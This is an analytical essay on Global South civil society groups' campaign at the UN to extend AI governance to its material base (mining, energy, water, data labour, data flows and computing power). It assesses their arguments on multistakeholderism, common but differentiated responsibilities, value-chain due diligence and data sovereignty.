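# Global South civil society's case for governing AI's material base at the United Nations

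## The organisations, the UN processes and the dispute over who decides

Since 2023 a group of civil society organisations has argued at the United Nations that rules for artificial intelligence (AI) should cover its material base: minerals and hardware, energy, water, land, the people who label data and moderate content, the data itself, and computing power. The organisations come from the Global South (the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific) or work in alliance with groups there. They argue that the South supplies much of the material base, suffers much of the damage and has little say in what companies do with it. They also argue that governments' attention to extreme risks from the most capable AI models crowds out development and environmental justice.

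The groups' case rests on the view that governments have the authority to make rules that bind mining companies and data centre owners, but are unlikely to use it in forums where those companies sit as their equals. People were making this argument at the UN before the current interest in AI, and some who share most of the groups' other aims disagree with it.

### The organisations

IT for Change, a research and advocacy organisation in Bengaluru, India, has written much of the material. Third World Network, in Penang, Malaysia, has worked for decades on trade, intellectual property and biodiversity, and brings those concerns to digital policy. Both belong to the Global Digital Justice Forum (the Forum), a coalition of development organisations, trade unions, feminist groups and digital rights networks. IT for Change runs the Forum's secretariat and, according to its web page *Global Digital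 Justice Forum*, its staff delivered the Forum's statements at a series of UN consultations in 2023 and 2024.

The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact*, filed in April 2023, lists fifteen of the coalition's members. Some are plainly Southern, such as the Latin American Information Agency and the feminist network DAWN. But the corporate watchdog SOMO and the Transnational Institute (TNI) have their offices in Amsterdam, and Oxfam International and Public Services International, a federation of trade unions, are worldwide bodies. By July 2026 the Forum was describing itself as a coalition of 45 organisations from the Global South, according to CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026), a news item from a project that supports civil society in digital policy. Elsewhere the Forum describes itself more accurately,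 adding "their allies in the Global North".

Its partner in 2026, the Global South Alliance, has stricter membership criteria. Members must be based in the South or led by people from there, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Amplifying Global South Voices in Digital Rights Policymaking*. The Alliance has 26 members in Africa, Asia and Latin America.

### From the Compact to Geneva

The Forum's 2023 paper was a contribution to the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states were then preparing. Between March and June 2023, the Forum took part in seven thematic consultations on the Compact, covering subjects from connectivity to AI. A second process began when the Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI (the AI advisory body) published an interim report in December 2023. Civil society groups responded in March 2024,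 and the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a network of organisations working on internet access and rights, published its own response, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), that May.

Also in March 2024, the Forum, IT for Change, Third World Network and APC met for three days in Penang to plan a common strategy. The first full text of the Compact, the "zero draft", came out in April. At least four revisions followed, and the groups commented on several of them. Member states adopted the Compact in September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. The AI advisory body delivered its final report the same month.

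The Compact promised two new institutions, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The General Assembly created both by consensus in 2025 through resolution 79/325. The United Nations (2026) convened the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with El Salvador and Estonia as co-chairs. Attendance counts differ. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three international lawyers, reports more than 4,200 people from nearly 170 states. The co-chairs' summary, as reported in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026), gives more than 3,000 participants, 163 national delegations and over 1,000 organisations from outside government.

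On 3 July, just before the meeting, the two Southern coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, published their position in the *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026). They asked the Dialogue to end AI extractivism, which means taking resources, including data, from places that keep little of the value. They also asked it to apply to AI the climate-law principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which states with more responsibility and means have greater obligations. Their other requests were to address corporate impunity in data and AI value chains, design data governance that delivers equity between countries, and invest in public computing power for the world.

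### Who should write the rules

The groups' position on decision-making goes back to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005 and whose texts still frame UN digital policy. Governments at Tunis called for an Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly meeting where states, companies, engineers and civil society talk but make no binding decisions. They also called for "enhanced cooperation", a process through which governments would deal with international public policy questions about the internet. The IGF has met ever since, but enhanced cooperation never got under way. Two UN working groups tried to define it, and neither reached agreement.

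The phrase "equal footing" has two meanings in this dispute. In the Tunis text, it means that all governments should carry out their roles on the same terms. This was an objection to the special position of the United States, which then supervised the internet's system of names and addresses. In the groups' papers, it means that companies take part in policymaking as the equals of governments, which the groups reject. The Global Digital Justice Forum argued in 2023 that such arrangements had given large technology companies "an illegitimate seat at the policy table".

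Who is to blame for the deadlock is disputed. In an April 2024 commentary for the South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank of developing countries, Anita Gurumurthy and three colleagues at IT for Change wrote that the United States and its technology companies had blocked enhanced cooperation for years by insisting that it be settled at the IGF. They call this a violation of the Tunis mandate, which confined the IGF to discussion. The deadlock is on record, but this account of its cause comes from one party to it, and any determined minority can block a body that works by consensus.

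Gurumurthy and colleagues treat data and AI as the present form of the "internet-related public policy issues" that governments took on at Tunis, and they criticised the Compact's zero draft for putting data and AI on a separate track. If they are right, governments already have a mandate to negotiate on AI and have neglected it for twenty years. Their argument is a stretch as a reading of a 2005 text, but it is a reasonable claim about where power in the digital economy has moved.

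A commentary on the Compact's fourth revision in Bot Populi, a digital-justice publication, explains why the groups distrust open discussion as a way of making policy. It argues that bringing states, companies and citizens together does not by itself produce a result in the public interest. Their interests conflict, and without an agreed procedure for weighing those interests, the best-resourced side tends to prevail. The commentary cites a count of more than 21 global multistakeholder initiatives on digital subjects since 2000, which in its view yielded only voluntary norms that suited powerful countries and large firms. It also cites COVAX, the public-private scheme for sharing Covid vaccines, which left poor countries waiting. COVAX is a weak example for this argument, because rich governments that bought up doses for themselves did much of the damage, and a process run by governments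 would leave those same states in charge.

This distrust leads to the demand for binding law. In 2023 the Global Digital Justice Forum wanted the International Telecommunication Regulations, a treaty, to include compulsory standards on interoperability, security and data protection. It also wanted ICANN, the Californian non-profit that coordinates internet names and addresses, to become an international body modelled on the Red Cross. *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the Forum's May 2026 submission, focused more on AI companies. It called for compulsory risk assessments before companies release high-risk systems, audits afterwards, and an independent mechanism to oversee both. The Forum wrote that voluntary safety commitments "have failed". IT for Change has sometimes been more patient. In its April 2024 commentary, it welcomed a proposed UN advisory service on digital human rights, a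 non-binding measure, because it thought a binding agreement was unlikely to come soon.

### The case for the multistakeholder model

Defenders of the multistakeholder model, in which companies, civil society and technical bodies take part alongside governments, point out that engineers and companies built and ran the internet with little direction from states, and that it spread across the world. In July 2024 a group of technologists wrote to the UN warning that the draft Compact might "mandate more centralized governance" and harm economies and societies. APC makes a milder version of the case. In a keynote at the July 2026 Dialogue, its programme director, Raman Jit Singh Chima, said that digital cooperation had succeeded when governments, civil society, engineers, academics and companies worked together (APC 2026).

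The Global Digital Justice Forum answered the technologists' letter in August 2024. It called the fear of a government takeover "misplaced and alarmist" because the draft already directed governments to work with everyone else. It said the inclusive, bottom-up internet described in the letter was an aspiration, and that a market-led approach had left half the world offline. That figure was too high. Two years later, the Forum and four other coalitions estimated that 2.2 billion people were offline, a little over a quarter of humanity. The broader reply still has some force, because people who defend the model for its openness have to account for those it leaves out.

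Censorship is the harder objection, because rules that strengthen governments also strengthen those that jail critics and shut down networks. *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), made for the UN's main bloc of developing countries at an early meeting on the Compact, asked for a text reaffirming each state's "sovereign right" to set national rules for internet use, in conformity with international law. China runs the world's most extensive online censorship system. Rights organisations see the danger in AI governance too. In ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), civil society groups objected to a "government-centric approach" to choosing the scientific panel and asked for safeguards against both state dominance and corporate capture.

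The Global Digital Justice Forum's 2023 paper asked for a binding right to encryption and condemned general requirements to scan messages on people's own devices as a disproportionate invasion of privacy. Its *The Johannesburg Communiqué for a Just Digital Future* (2025) attacks "political and corporate authoritarianism". The Forum has also insisted from the beginning that people at the margins of society, including Indigenous peoples, small farmers and informal workers, must help set the agenda so that governments do not negotiate alone. However, states would have to write these protections into any treaty, and the states most inclined to censor would take part in the negotiations.

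In practice the groups have moved somewhat closer to their critics' position. IT for Change was one of 32 signatories to Derechos Digitales' *Multistakeholder Participation in the United Nations Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a letter to the Dialogue's co-chairs that APC, Access Now and ARTICLE 19 also signed. The signatories asked for at least half of the speaking time to go to "non-governmental stakeholders", a category that includes companies, and the Forum repeated the request in its May submission. The Forum also proposed an advisory group, modelled on the IGF's, through which every constituency could give its views on the outcomes. These proposals fit the groups' earlier position only if companies may speak in a dialogue but governments alone adopt the rules. The Global Dialogue adopts no rules, so it has not yet tested that distinction.

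### Whom the groups speak for

The Forum represents no electorate and has no member states. It says it developed its 2023 paper through months of discussion with communities in the South, and that six other organisations, most of them Latin American, validated the result. That is more consultation than many advocacy papers get, but it doesn't give the Forum a mandate to speak for the South. The G77 is the closest thing the South has to an official voice.

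Southern governments and civil society hold similar views on the distribution of technology. The G77's 2024 statement called for technology transfer on favourable terms, an end to "technological monopoly" and a leading role for the UN. It also insisted that member states drive the process throughout. This matches the Forum's view of legitimacy, except that it leaves less room for other participants. The South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) raises the same concern about dependence on foreign AI that companies have trained on a country's own data. But the G77's long list of priorities in 2024 omitted mines, water use and the working conditions of data labellers. At that stage, the demand to govern AI's material base came far more from civil society than from Southern governments.

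Human rights divide them further. The lawyers at EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the bloc's statement to the July 2026 Dialogue. Uruguay, which read out the *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), did invoke international human rights law when it spoke for itself. Bloc statements have to satisfy every member, so the omission doesn't show what each government thinks, but it suggests that the rights protections in the Forum's programme would need support from outside the bloc, or from members willing to break with it.

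Southern civil society groups disagree among themselves. APC, which has 73 member organisations and is active in over 60 countries, belongs to the Forum, and by its own account it convened the coalition's February 2025 strategy meeting in Johannesburg with IT for Change. But during the negotiations on the Compact, APC published a separate wish list. Like the Forum, it disliked a text that put states and big technology companies on the same level. It also praised digital governance for being "distributed and decentralised", and thought existing multistakeholder platforms gave companies enough of a voice. APC opposed a new fund for AI in developing countries because it thought basic digital equality came first, while the Forum has asked for international public finance to build AI capacity in the South. The Forum's papers therefore do not represent a single Southern view, because even the Forum's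 members disagree about whether AI should be the priority.

### Access to the Geneva meeting

Five civil society coalitions, including the Forum and the Global South Alliance, assessed the July 2026 Dialogue in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They called the meeting an important start, but reported that women and Indigenous peoples were underrepresented and that chances for direct exchange between governments and everyone else "remained limited". For next time, they asked organisers to confirm speakers once their names are on the list, announce panel changes at least two weeks ahead, and find a way to hear people who attend but cannot get the floor.

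Travel costs and visas also affect who can take part. In April 2026 Southern governments, through the G77 and China, asked for travel support so that representatives of developing countries could attend. The five coalitions want the secretariat to help participants from the South obtain visas. The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027. During the talks on the Compact, APC warned that moving the centre of UN digital governance from Geneva to New York would make it harder for Southern states and civil society to take part.

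## Minerals, energy, water and labour: why the groups want rules for the whole value chain

The terms "life cycle" and "users" determine how much of AI's material base the Compact covers. In paragraph 8(i), governments promise a responsible approach to the life cycle of digital technologies, which they define as "pre-design" to "decommissioning". In paragraph 22, they promise to uphold human rights law throughout that life cycle so that users can benefit safely. In June 2024, before the text was final, IT for Change asked negotiators to replace "life cycle" with "value chain", meaning everyone and everything that contributes to a product or suffers its effects.

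### What each term covers

Some of the hardware behind a chatbot, such as hard disks and backup batteries, may contain cobalt, and mines in the Democratic Republic of Congo produce more than 70% of the world's supply. Factories, many of them in Taiwan, make the chatbot's chips, and contract workers in Nairobi or Manila label its training data. The chatbot runs in a data centre that draws on a town's power and water, and the operator scraps the servers within a few years.

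The Compact's life cycle has eleven stages: pre-design, design, development, evaluation, testing, deployment, use, sale, procurement, operation and decommissioning. These cover data labelling (under development), data centres' power and water (under operation) and scrapped servers (under decommissioning), but not mining or manufacturing. Paragraph 22 is narrower still. A value chain includes miners, factory workers, data labellers, people living near data centres and scrap workers, but they are not users of the chatbot, or it does not harm them as users.

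Environmental scientists routinely start a product's life cycle with the extraction of raw materials, but the Compact's list of stages leaves out mining. That list grew during the talks. The June draft, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), revision 2, mentioned only design, development, deployment and use. All eleven stages appear in the next revision, the United Nations' *GDC Rev 3 silence procedure* (2024), but the additions mostly concern what developers, sellers and buyers do with a system.

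The Global Digital Justice Forum had already objected in May 2024, in its *Virtual Consultation on the Global Digital Compact* (2024), that the draft reduced human rights to bias and violations in the "product life cycle". It wanted the text to cover livelihoods, decent work and the environment as well. The later commentary in Bot Populi made the same complaint about paragraph 22. Both criticisms of the wording are reasonable, but the adopted paragraph also calls on companies to apply the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights. Under those principles, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, a company should also deal with abuses by its suppliers. The Compact therefore refers to the value chain indirectly, without imposing an obligation.

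### The argument

Put together from the groups' papers, the case for wider rules runs as follows:

1. AI needs minerals, hardware, energy, water and human labour.
2. The costs of supplying them fall disproportionately on the South.
3. The companies and countries that profit could prevent or repair the harm.
4. National law does not make them do so.
5. International rules on AI should therefore cover the supply of these inputs.

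In its response to the AI advisory body, the Latin American digital rights organisation Derechos Digitales (2024) wrote that some countries benefit from AI while others are left with electronic waste, "predatory mining" that sometimes uses child labour, and precarious work such as data labelling.

Nobody seriously disputes that AI needs these inputs. The difficult questions are how much of them it uses, and where.

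### Where the costs fall

Data centres used about 448 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and could use 945 by 2030, according to *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (2026), a report from the UN University's water institute (UNU-INWEH). Generating 945 terawatt-hours would emit the equivalent of 399 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, which is less than 1% of current world emissions. These figures cover all data centres, including those that stream video and host ordinary websites.

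Most of this electricity is used outside the poorer countries. The International Energy Agency estimated that the United States accounted for 45% of data-centre electricity use in 2024, China for 25% and Europe for 15%, which leaves 15% for everyone else. The strain on power grids and the local air pollution therefore fall mainly on Americans, Chinese and Europeans, often the poorer ones. Residents of south Memphis, Tennessee, have fought the gas turbines at xAI's data centre there. Climate change does hit poor countries harder, whatever the source of the emissions.

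Water is similar. The same agency estimated that data centres consume about 560 billion litres a year, much of it at the power stations that supply them. People withdraw thousands of times as much fresh water, some 4,000 cubic kilometres a year. But a small share of the global total can still matter to a town whose aquifer is shrinking, and some of the best-known disputes have been in the South. In 2024, a Chilean environmental court partly reversed Google's permit for a data centre in Santiago because the review had not considered how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google said it would start again with an air-cooled design.

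The groups overstate their case on minerals. Most cobalt and lithium goes into batteries, above all for cars and phones. In early estimates, the International Energy Agency expects data centres to use about 2% of the world's copper and silicon by 2030, somewhat more of its rare earths and about a tenth of its gallium, a metal used in some chips and power electronics. Nearly all gallium comes from China. Mining in Congo does grave harm, but AI accounts for little of the demand. Rules for battery makers would do more to protect cobalt miners, and the European Union (EU) has already written supply-chain duties for cobalt and lithium into its battery law, though it has delayed them.

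Data labelling is a better example for the groups, because AI companies are the main buyers. Bot Populi describes workers in India, Kenya, the Philippines and Mexico who label data and moderate content without minimum wage guarantees or labour protection. The best-known pay figures date from January 2023, when *Time* magazine reported that Kenyan workers who labelled violent and sexual text for OpenAI, through the contractor Sama, took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour. AI companies have since hired many doctors, lawyers and programmers to train models, often in rich countries and at far higher rates, but the low-paid work remains. The Global Digital Justice Forum stressed in its May 2026 submission that women do much of this "precarious and invisible labour".

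AI hardware could produce 2.5 million tonnes of electronic waste a year, according to *AI data centres electricity use nears country scale levels finds report*, a Physics World article on the UN University study. The world discarded 62 million tonnes of electronics in 2022, and less than a quarter went through documented recycling. Some of the rest ends up with informal scrap workers in Africa and Asia.

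The electricity figures count against the claim that most of AI's physical burden falls on the South. It is more convincing to say that the South's burden is large relative to its benefits. Physics World reports the study's finding that those who benefit least from AI often bear a disproportionate share of the burden, and that mining affects Southern regions with no data centres at all. Loudoun County in Virginia has the world's densest cluster of data centres but collects a great deal of tax from them, while a mining town in Congo has no comparable income from AI.

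### Companies' power and the limits of national law

Large AI companies could address much of this. They choose where to build and how to cool their servers, and they can set wages and require counselling in labelling contracts. But they have less influence further down the chain. A company that rents servers may not know which mines supplied the metals in them, because one firm made the chips and another refined the metals.

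Countries have applied national law to some of these companies. Besides the Chilean case, Kenya's Court of Appeal ruled in September 2024 that content moderators could sue Meta in Kenya, although a contractor had employed them. Congo suspended cobalt exports in 2025 and then introduced quotas, which shows that a dominant producer can have considerable power over a supply chain.

Courts in the companies' home countries have been less helpful. In March 2024 a US appeals court dismissed a claim against Apple, Alphabet, Dell, Microsoft and Tesla by Congolese families whose children had died or been injured in cobalt mines. The court held that buying cobalt through a global supply chain did not make the companies participants in a venture with the mines. That ruling supports the groups' argument for rules covering the whole value chain better than any of the environmental figures. Derechos Digitales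 adds that a single country struggles to trace labour and environmental compliance along the AI production chain. It wants the UN to supply that information.

### Common but differentiated responsibilities

Even if international rules are justified, governments would still have to decide what each state owes. The groups turn to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities to settle this. The 1992 Rio Declaration bases the principle on differences in how much states have contributed to environmental damage and how much money and technology they command. The UN climate convention of the same year applied it by listing countries. Those classed as developed had to take the lead in cutting emissions, and the richest of them had to help pay for action elsewhere.

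The groups brought the principle into their papers on AI in March 2024 and used it again that August, in the last weeks of the Compact negotiations. By May 2026 it had become central. The Forum asked the Global Dialogue to recognise it as a "ground norm for international AI governance", citing solidarity and the need to redress the long-term effects of extractivism.

The analogy works for capacity, since the countries with the most advanced AI industries can afford more than Kenya or Bolivia. It is harder to apply to responsibility for harm. Carbon dioxide mixes in the atmosphere, and scientists can add up each country's emissions over a century. AI's harms include polluted rivers, depleted aquifers and traumatised moderators, which have no common unit. Companies also cause much of the damage through subsidiaries and suppliers in other countries, so it isn't obvious which state should answer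 for it. UNU-INWEH wants AI's carbon, water and land footprints to be visible and comparable, which would supply part of the missing measurement but would not cover labour.

China is the hardest case because the climate convention counts it as a developing country, yet it uses a quarter of the world's data-centre electricity, refines most of the world's cobalt, and is home to technology companies that the groups themselves call dominant. If governments copied the convention's 1992 lists into AI policy, Portugal would have greater obligations than China. The principle obviously appeals to Beijing. At the UN Environment Assembly in December 2025, Brazil, speaking for the BRICS countries, including China, called for it to be recognised, as did the African group and the Latin American and Caribbean group, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 1–12 December 2025* (2025).

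The Forum's submission offers no test for deciding which states owe more, and it recommends building on a BRICS leaders' statement on AI. A workable test would drop the old lists and measure each country's share of computing power, or of AI companies' revenue. That would place China among the countries with the heaviest obligations. It would also fit the Rio Declaration's reasoning better than a fixed division between North and South, although the groups would probably lose some allies among governments.

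### The remedies they propose

The groups want to make companies responsible for their suppliers through due diligence. This would require a company to look for human rights and environmental harm in its value chain, act on what it finds and help those affected. In May 2026, the Forum asked the Global Dialogue to affirm that states must ensure due diligence in digital value chains. APC wants developers to assess environmental and human rights impacts at every stage of the "life cycle/value chain". Its use of both terms suggests that it cares less than IT for Change about the choice between them.

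The EU has the most ambitious law of this kind, a 2024 directive that covers large companies and most of their suppliers. It also applies to foreign companies with enough sales in Europe, so it could cover American AI companies without the US government's consent. But it doesn't cover the disposal of products after they are sold, which leaves out electronic waste. In December 2025, EU negotiators agreed to limit it to the very largest companies and delay it until 2029. It is also somewhat awkward for groups that object to the spread of European data rules in Africa to depend on the EU to police African mines. And due diligence can backfire if companies stop buying from risky places. Many small-scale miners in eastern Congo lost income after the United States passed a disclosure rule on conflict minerals in 2010.

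A company's home state could also act. In May 2024 the Forum complained that the Compact contained no duty on states to prevent abuses by businesses within their territory or jurisdiction. It also wanted states to make clear that companies based there must respect human rights throughout their operations. This second demand was modest, because it follows the UN Guiding Principles almost word for word. Governments left it out of a non-binding text thirteen years after endorsing the principles, which suggests that anything stronger would be hard to win.

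The draft UN treaty on business and human rights is a stronger proposal. The Human Rights Council opened the process in 2014 at the initiative of Ecuador and South Africa, with the United States and European members voting against it. States had still not agreed on a text by the end of 2025. A treaty could give victims a route to court in the country where a company has its headquarters, which the Congolese families lacked. But it would bind only the states that joined, and the US government has shown little interest in joining.

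### What governments agreed to

The Compact does address the environment. In paragraph 8(e), governments say they will use digital technologies for sustainability while minimising their negative environmental impacts. In 11(e), they commit to promoting sustainability across their life cycle, including by using resources more efficiently. The zero draft, the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* of April 2024, was more specific. Under it, governments would have agreed on principles for digital environmental sustainability and applied them when buying equipment. It also named the design, production, use and disposal of devices, but manufacturing was later removed from the text.

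The commitment in paragraph 21(e) is to keep supply chains stable and resilient, which protects buyers against shortages but does nothing for the people who work in those chains. Paragraph 53, in the part on AI, promises efforts to address "potential" negative impacts on labour, employment and the environment. The word "potential" is rather striking given the groups' detailed submissions on mines and labelling contracts.

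In its final report, the AI advisory body likewise listed excessive consumption of energy, water and materials among AI's risks, but none of its seven recommendations would oblige a company to reduce its environmental harm. The recommendations dealt with a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, technical standards, training, a fund, data and a small UN office, any of which could address that harm.

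Governments came closest to the groups' demand at the Environment Assembly in Nairobi, where Kenya proposed a resolution on the environmental sustainability of AI, co-sponsored by the EU. The draft asked the UN Environment Programme to study AI systems "across their lifecycle" and encouraged water efficiency in AI infrastructure. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that many delegations found the language on water and energy too prescriptive, while others replied that the impacts were well documented. According to a news report carried by Little Bunker (2025), Norway and Colombia joined Kenya and the EU in supporting the life-cycle wording, while Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates wanted it removed. The wording and the references to AI's water and energy consumption were removed.

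The remaining text contained a general encouragement to minimise AI's environmental impacts and a request for an information report, subject to the availability of resources. The Council of the EU's *Assessment of UNEA-7* called the result "less ambitious than what we had hoped for" but valued the clear mandate it gave the UN Environment Programme. The governments' positions matter for the groups' account of North and South, because a Southern government wrote the proposal, European governments backed it, and two Gulf states in the G77 helped to weaken it.

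### Whether AI forums are the right place

Critics can fairly ask why any of this belongs in AI governance. Climate negotiators already deal with emissions. The International Labour Organization decided in 2025 to draw up a binding convention on platform work, which could protect many data labellers. The Basel Convention controls international shipments of hazardous waste and, since January 2025, has required the importing country's consent for all electronic waste. A two-day AI dialogue would add little expertise on mine tailings, and discussing them would leave less time for AI itself. APC supports due diligence, but during the Compact talks it warned against "unnecessary duplication of initiatives and processes", which smaller organisations lack the resources to follow.

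The groups' demands keep expanding. Bot Populi lists oil companies' use of AI to find new reserves among the harms, and the Forum wants governments to redesign international rules on trade, tax and intellectual property. The Forum argues that AI governance "cannot be disembedded from global governance for structural justice". Taken literally, that makes AI policy depend on reforming most of the world economy and leaves negotiators without a clear place to start.

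A better reply is that the specialised forums are not producing these rules. At the same Nairobi assembly, Colombia and Oman proposed steps towards international rules on minerals. The Council of the EU recorded that numerous states opposed anything resembling a path to treaty talks, and that the text was "watered down considerably". Governments settled for dialogues and specified that these would not open a new negotiating track. Devex's *Governments adopt UNEA-7 resolution on critical minerals and metals* reports that 186 countries agreed to the non-binding resolution and the United States did not vote. This answers those who would leave mining to the environment ministries. But the same governments sit in the AI meetings in Geneva, and there is little reason to expect them to accept a path to treaty talks there.

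AI governance can contribute most where AI companies hold information or buying power that others lack. Only they know how much power and water a model's training took, and they set the terms of labelling contracts. An AI agreement could include rules on disclosure and procurement without becoming a mining treaty. The UN took a first step on 23 June 2026, two weeks before the Global Dialogue. It called on large AI companies to publish the full environmental cost of their data centres and to run them all on renewable power by 2030, The Straits Times reported in *UN chief calls on AI firms to come clean on environmental costs* (2026). The request covers data centres, which are mostly in rich countries and China, and companies are free to ignore it.

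## Data and computing power: concentration, dependence and the demand for public infrastructure

American and Chinese companies run most of the data centres behind AI, and the groups see this as a cause of both dependence and environmental damage. In their view, a country that lacks both computing power and control over its data has to buy back products that its own people helped to make. They want each country to decide how its data cross borders, and they want computing power that is publicly financed and controlled ("public compute").

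### How concentrated AI is

The figures most often quoted come from a 2021 report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. It found that the United States and China accounted for about 90% of the market value of the world's largest digital platforms, a figure that Gurumurthy and colleagues repeated in their 2024 commentary for the South Centre. The UNCTAD report also found that the two countries had received 94% of funding for AI start-ups over the previous five years. Both figures predate ChatGPT, and they show where investors expected profits and where new companies could find money, but do not establish who controls AI.

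The July 2026 joint statement, which the African digital policy organisation CIPESA (2026) republished, says that a handful of American and Chinese companies control over 90% of AI data-centre capacity, but it gives no source. The figure resembles a finding by Oxford University researchers, reported by the *New York Times* in June 2025, that American and Chinese companies operated more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI work. If the figure comes from that research, it is a count of data centres, not a measure of their capacity. The Oxford finding is still the best evidence of control, because an operator can cut off a customer and must obey its own government wherever the data centre is.

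A third measure is the share of visits to the main language-model websites. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026) cites an analysis by the think tank RAND, which found that American models received about 93% of these visits in August 2025 and Chinese models about 6%. People can switch websites in a minute, so a large share of visits gives a company less power than owning the servers does. Website visits also leave out models that people download and run themselves, where Chinese developers are strongest.

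### The claim to data

Civil society groups in the Global South argue that people there produce valuable data, but companies elsewhere keep most of the gain because they own the computers and software that turn the data into products. They add that rules guaranteeing the free movement of data across borders make this arrangement hard to change. Because the data come out of a society's common life, the groups conclude that its people are entitled to a share of the value and a say in how others use the data. They call the pattern data extractivism and the entitlement data sovereignty.

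Gurumurthy (2026) gives the fullest version in *Why a cross-track approach is necessary*, written for a UN working group on data governance of which she is a member. She describes data from public services and everyday economic activity flowing to a few Northern firms and returning as platforms and AI systems. ETC Group, a biodiversity and technology organisation that belongs to the Forum, told the working group that in farming, for example, platform owners and financiers capture much of the value of the data, partly by building carbon credits and other financial products on it.

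The argument about value fits some data better than others. Developers trained the best-known language models largely on the public web, where English dominates. A country whose languages barely appear online has contributed little to those models, so its complaint is really about neglect. The argument fits farm readings and ride-hailing records better, because local people produce them and a foreign company may hold the only full set. Even with these records, most of the value comes from combining many of them, and Bot Populi acknowledges that there is no globally accepted way to value data.

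The claim about free flows is about trade law. Canada told the working group that it seeks binding trade clauses against data localisation (requirements to keep data in the country), with exceptions for legitimate public policy. Gurumurthy wants data flows kept out of trade talks altogether, because such clauses can stop a government from changing its policy later. But restrictions alone don't build an industry. China kept out many foreign platforms and developed its own AI, helped by a huge home market, plentiful capital and many engineers. Russia has had strict localisation rules since 2015 and is far behind in AI.

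The hardest question is who has the claim. The Global Digital Justice Forum wrote in 2023 that AI's social value should go to the communities whose data made it possible. It cited a Māori licence that requires anyone who builds on the community's language data to make the product available to the community and return it to a common pool. The Māori community is easy to identify and has its own institutions, but neither is true of a ride-hailing app's passengers. In practice, a government would probably claim to act for them.

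### Shared formats and shared rules

The Compact promotes "interoperable" data governance, a term the groups think obscures the difference between two ideas. Technical interoperability means common formats and protocols, so that one hospital's computer can read another's records. The groups favour it, partly because it helps people leave a dominant platform. Interoperable governance means that countries align their data laws, or accept each other's as good enough, so that data can move freely between them. Countries can share technical standards without aligning their laws, just as they use the same shipping containers under different customs laws.

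The International Chamber of Commerce told the working group that the conflict between data flows and national control is a "false dichotomy", since countries can recognise each other's rules while keeping their own. Civil society groups reply that aligned rules usually cover privacy and security but not who profits. Derechos Digitales warned of a race to the bottom in which the economies that already gain from data set the criteria. Canada, which supports alignment, conceded that large companies with the staff to handle legal change may benefit first.

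Gurumurthy proposes "bounded openness" as an alternative, in which systems are compatible but the law limits who may use the data and for what purpose. This is sensible for health or farm databases, but it could burden ordinary commerce, especially small African firms that must satisfy dozens of different national laws. The African Union's data policy framework, which she cites with approval, is meant to ease that burden by coordinating rules within the continent while respecting national sovereignty.

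### The example of genetic sequences

Biologists have argued about the same problem for years. The Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 agreement attached to the UN biodiversity convention, lets countries require a company to get consent before it takes a plant or microbe, and to share the benefits. But laboratories can now read an organism's genome and post the sequence online. The main network of sequence databases allows "free and unrestricted access", even to anonymous users. Bot Populi, drawing on work by Third World Network, explains that a drug company can use a sequence and patent what it develops without the country of origin knowing.

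Open access has saved lives too. Scientists in China posted the genome of the Covid virus in January 2020, and vaccine developers began work within days. Having to get a permit for each download would have slowed them. The vaccines then went first to rich countries, so the episode supports both the case for open data and the complaint about who benefits from it.

Governments settled on a compromise that leaves the databases open. Parties to the biodiversity convention agreed on the Cali Fund in 2024 and launched it in February 2025. Larger companies in industries that use sequence data should pay it 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue, and at least half the money should go to Indigenous peoples and local communities. Supporters spoke of raising up to a billion dollars a year, but the convention doesn't oblige companies to pay. The start-up TierraViva AI made the first contribution,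 $1,000, in late 2025.

Since 2023 the Forum has asked for a mechanism like the Nagoya Protocol for "global data public goods", such as the health and food databases that UN bodies build. The Cali Fund is a better template for AI than the protocol itself. A language model is trained on billions of documents together, so nobody can trace a given sale back to one country's contribution. This makes individual permits unworkable, but a levy on revenue doesn't require such tracing. The fund's receipts give an indication of how much a voluntary levy might raise.

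### Objections to data sovereignty

Economists dislike the comparison of data with minerals because people can reuse data without loss. Copying a Kenyan dataset leaves the original in place, unlike exporting a tonne of cobalt from Congo. Gurumurthy answers that the collector often has exclusive control of the combined data and protects it as a trade secret. That is a good answer, but it supports making companies share data. The Forum asked in 2023 for compulsory data sharing by dominant platforms, and Gurumurthy would narrow trade-secret protection for datasets. Both demands follow from the groups' reasoning more directly than localisation does.

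Localisation forces companies to duplicate servers or leave small markets, and their customers pay for it. Canada and the International Chamber of Commerce stress compliance costs, and studies by the OECD and the World Trade Organization project higher world output under open data rules. Gurumurthy replies that such totals don't show who gains, and that countries may need restrictions while domestic firms and public institutions build their skills. This is the old argument for protecting infant industries. Such protection has worked in some countries and sheltered bad companies in others. Localisation also gives less control than it seems to, because under a 2018 US law, American courts can order American cloud companies to hand over data they hold abroad.

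State surveillance is a more serious worry. Gurumurthy cites Iran's submission, among others, in support of collective rights over data. In it, Iran says that societies have rights in the data they produce and calls for respect for digital sovereignty. Iran's government cut most of the country off the internet for about a week during protests in November 2019. Local police can also get data more easily when companies must store it locally.

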